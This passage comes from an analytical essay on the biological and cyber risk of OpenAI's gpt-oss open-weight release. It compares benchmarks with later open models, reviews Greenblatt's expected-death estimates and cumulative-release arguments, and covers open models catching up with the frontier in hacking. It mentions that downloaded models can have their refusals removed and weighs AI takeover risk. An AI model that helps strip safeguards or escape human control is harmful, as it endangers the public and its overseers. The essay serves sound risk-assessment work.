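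The correction supports OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss added little to the risk from open models. But it also means that this risk was already higher than the existing models' scores indicated.

TroubleshootingBench is the exception. gpt-oss led there even without browsing or biology training, which together added only 2 points to its score. If R1-0528 had gained the same 2 points, it would still have trailed the fine-tuned model by more than 5. Troubleshooting was also one of the few skills where models still trailed human experts, so an advance there matters more than one on a test that every model passes easily. The advance was small, though, since 5 points is about three of the 52 questions.

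OpenAI's comparison also left out how easy each model is to run and fine-tune, and how often it makes up facts. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that these could affect a model's marginal risk. gpt-oss-120b fits on one data-centre processor, while DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, with about a trillion, each need a server with many processors. At an illustrative $2 per processor-hour, renting 16 processors costs $32 an hour, which wouldn't stop a group with any funding. The difference matters more to someone who wants to work offline on their own machine, or to fine-tune a model on a small budget. However, gpt-oss's tendency to make up facts is a reason to think it adds less risk.

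In cybersecurity, OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3, so it had no evidence about how far the release advanced open models. It relied instead on the finding that the model could not complete a simulated attack by itself. CAISI later compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek's open models, and gpt-oss did much better on hacking tests. The release therefore probably advanced open models more in hacking than in biology, though from a low level.

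### Many small steps

Wallace and colleagues warn that successive open-weight models could push the frontier to High or Critical capability "even without any clear step change improvements". They therefore say developers should consider absolute risk as well as the added risk from each release.

An invented example shows how. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60, the best open model scores 46, and developers call any gain under 5 points insignificant. Five companies then release models in turn, each 3 points better than the last:

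46 → 49 → 52 → 55 → 58 → 61.

The fifth release crosses the threshold. Each company can truthfully report that it added only 3 points to what was already available, but the five releases together added 15. The fifth company can also argue that withholding its model would have achieved little, since the public already had one that scored 58.

OpenAI's definition of High capability in biology avoids this problem by using a fixed baseline. It compares the help a model gives with the tools available in 2021, however good other companies' models have become. So the finding that gpt-oss stayed below High matters more than the comparison with those models. If that finding is wrong, the comparison shows only that other companies had published similarly dangerous models.

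Wallace and colleagues thought that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach the High capability level. Releasing them safely would then require new approaches, such as weights that resist harmful fine-tuning, and society would need better defences against biological and cyber attacks.

### Greenblatt's verdict

Ryan Greenblatt tentatively supported the release. In *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results*, Greenblatt judged that it would prevent more deaths than it caused in the long run, but would cause perhaps 2,000 deaths from bioterrorism in expectation. That figure is an average over possible outcomes. In most of them nobody dies because of gpt-oss, and in a very few a pandemic kills millions.

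The figure of 2,000 includes only deaths that would not have happened without the release, so it is an estimate of marginal risk. Greenblatt thought the number would be higher if OpenAI were the only developer, or if every other developer were at least as careful.

The reasoning comes from *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (Greenblatt, 2025), a post written two months before the release. It estimates that open models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more expected deaths a year than if nobody published such weights and hosted models had good safeguards. Most of those deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which Greenblatt says killed about 30 million people. Greenblatt put the added chance at "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year. An increase of exactly 0.1% would mean 30,000 expected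 deaths a year, and reaching 100,000 would take an increase of about 0.33%.

A commenter, Vasco Grilo, compared this with past deaths from epidemics. Grilo estimated that epidemics killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population a year between 1900 and 2023, which would be about 2.4 million people a year today. Another 100,000 deaths would be an increase of about 4%. Grilo didn't know whether that was too high or too low, and Greenblatt called the estimate very uncertain.

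Greenblatt did not explain how the 2,000 follows from the 100,000. Multiplying 100,000 by his 25% chance that gpt-oss meets the definition of High gives 25,000 a year. The 2,000 is 8% of that, which would make sense if other open models could do most of the same harm anyway.

Greenblatt weighed these deaths against a much larger danger, that future AI systems escape human control. Open weights let researchers outside the AI companies retrain models, study their internal workings and use versions that don't refuse, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt estimated that AI takeover and other AI-related causes would kill about 20% of people in expectation, or roughly 1.6 billion. Lowering that number by one part in 800,000 would offset 2,000 deaths.

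The verdict therefore depends almost entirely on how likely one thinks such a catastrophe is. Someone who thinks it very unlikely has no reason to accept the deaths, and Greenblatt agrees that without this benefit, releasing models that clearly help amateurs would do more harm than good. Greenblatt's employer, Redwood Research, expected to use gpt-oss in its own work, so it also stood to gain from the release.

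Greenblatt accepted that OpenAI's tests gave fairly strong evidence that gpt-oss was not much better than other open models in biology, but considered the total risk from models this capable more important "for avoiding a race to the bottom". If every developer looks only at marginal risk, meaning the risk its release adds to that of models already published, no developer considers whether models this capable should be public at all.

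### OpenAI's benefits and the view that the risk is negligible

OpenAI also saw a benefit that its risk comparison doesn't include. According to NDTV, Altman said that without the release, the world would have been "mostly built on Chinese open source models", and that this was one factor in the decision. OpenAI therefore treated the availability of Chinese models both as evidence that the release was safe and as a reason to make it. The openness of its comparison is more valuable because OpenAI had a strong commercial and political interest in finding that the marginal risk was small.

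A commenter on Greenblatt's post thought gpt-oss posed "next to zero risk." If that is right, the release added almost no risk, whatever else was available. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues gives this view some support but was too small to confirm it.

Another commenter, who had worked in a laboratory, drew a more cautious conclusion from similar doubts. The commenter argued that written tests are poor predictors of what someone can do with real cells and viruses, so nobody knows how much risk these models pose. This conclusion fits the evidence better than a confident claim that the risk is close to zero.

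### Open models in late 2026

Newer open models have since left gpt-oss far behind. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched the overall capability of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from six months earlier, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI's scores for several models, in per cent, show the distance:

| Test | gpt-oss | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
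| Software engineering (SWE-bench Verified) | 42.6 | 75.3 | 73.6 |
| PhD-level science (GPQA) | 71.2 | 91.4 | 90.4 |

Two stronger models followed that summer. Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July and promised to publish the weights within ten days, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 then matched its score of 60 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results on economically useful tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 63, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In May, Epoch AI had estimated that the best open models trailed the best hosted ones by four months on average.

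The most detailed measurements are in cybersecurity. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, the model got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

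AISI made no special effort to bring out the open models' full capability, so its estimate is not a worst case either. The open models were also cheaper to run. One long attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro made less progress.

In October 2026, Epoch AI put the gap at 6 to 7 months, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. The two estimates overlap and come from different tests and different models, so they are not evidence that open models fell further behind between July and October. Axios reported in August 2026 that Z.ai had delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, because of how good it considered the model at hacking. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached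 users into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

Nobody appears to have published an equally careful estimate for biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber results. The closest estimate is from the non-profit SaferAI, which placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts hosted models around four months ahead, but this seems to refer to general capability.

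A small test supports the same conclusion. In *Asking open models about molecular biology*, the biologists Constantinides and Quick (2026) gave several models one harmless question about a laboratory method. Quick, an expert on the subject, scored the best answers from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 85%, compared with 75% for Claude Opus 5. One question can't establish a ranking, but these results make it unlikely that open models are years behind in biology.

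### The risk from gpt-oss today

gpt-oss now adds almost nothing to what an attacker can get, because someone looking for the most capable open model would choose another. A possible exception is an attacker with little hardware. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that the best open model that runs on a single processor scores 23 points below the overall leader on the Artificial Analysis index, while the best that runs on one server is 10 points below. Even there, newer small models have probably overtaken gpt-oss. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware catch up with the frontier within a year.

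The release could therefore add substantially to the risk only while gpt-oss was better than other open models at something an attacker needed. Its lead in hacking lasted some months, judging by CAISI's scores from December 2025. It is unknown how long it led in laboratory troubleshooting.

Meanwhile, the absolute risk from open models has grown. GLM-5.2 matches the general capability of GPT-5.2, a successor to the gpt-5-thinking model that OpenAI treated as High in biology. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and remove its refusals. General capability is only a rough guide to biological capability, but open models have probably reached a level at which OpenAI would not deploy a hosted model without special safeguards. Their capability rose through a series of releases much like the one Wallace and colleagues warned about.

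### OpenAI's later open-weight models

OpenAI has published more open weights since, but it did not repeat the worst-case study for gpt-oss-safeguard, the one release closely related to gpt-oss. OpenAI made this pair of models by further training the two gpt-oss models, and released them in October 2025. They sort content according to a policy the user supplies. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) states that the training included no additional biological or cybersecurity data, and that the earlier worst-case estimate therefore "cross applies". This is reasonable, because the original weights were already public and an attacker had little to gain from the new versions.

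OpenAI's other open releases were much smaller or more specialised. They include a research model with 0.4 billion parameters and Privacy Filter, a 2026 release that OpenAI describes as a small model for finding and masking personal information in text. Neither could plausibly help with weapons.

In April 2026, OpenAI's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face still listed gpt-oss-120b as its most advanced open model. Its release announcements from late September to early November 2026 include no open-weight model. Mozilla's technology chief wrote that "a major US lab returned to open weights" in the summer of 2026, but did not name the lab in that passage. OpenAI does not appear to have published a second malicious fine-tuning study, so its method remains untested in the harder case of an open model that might reach High.
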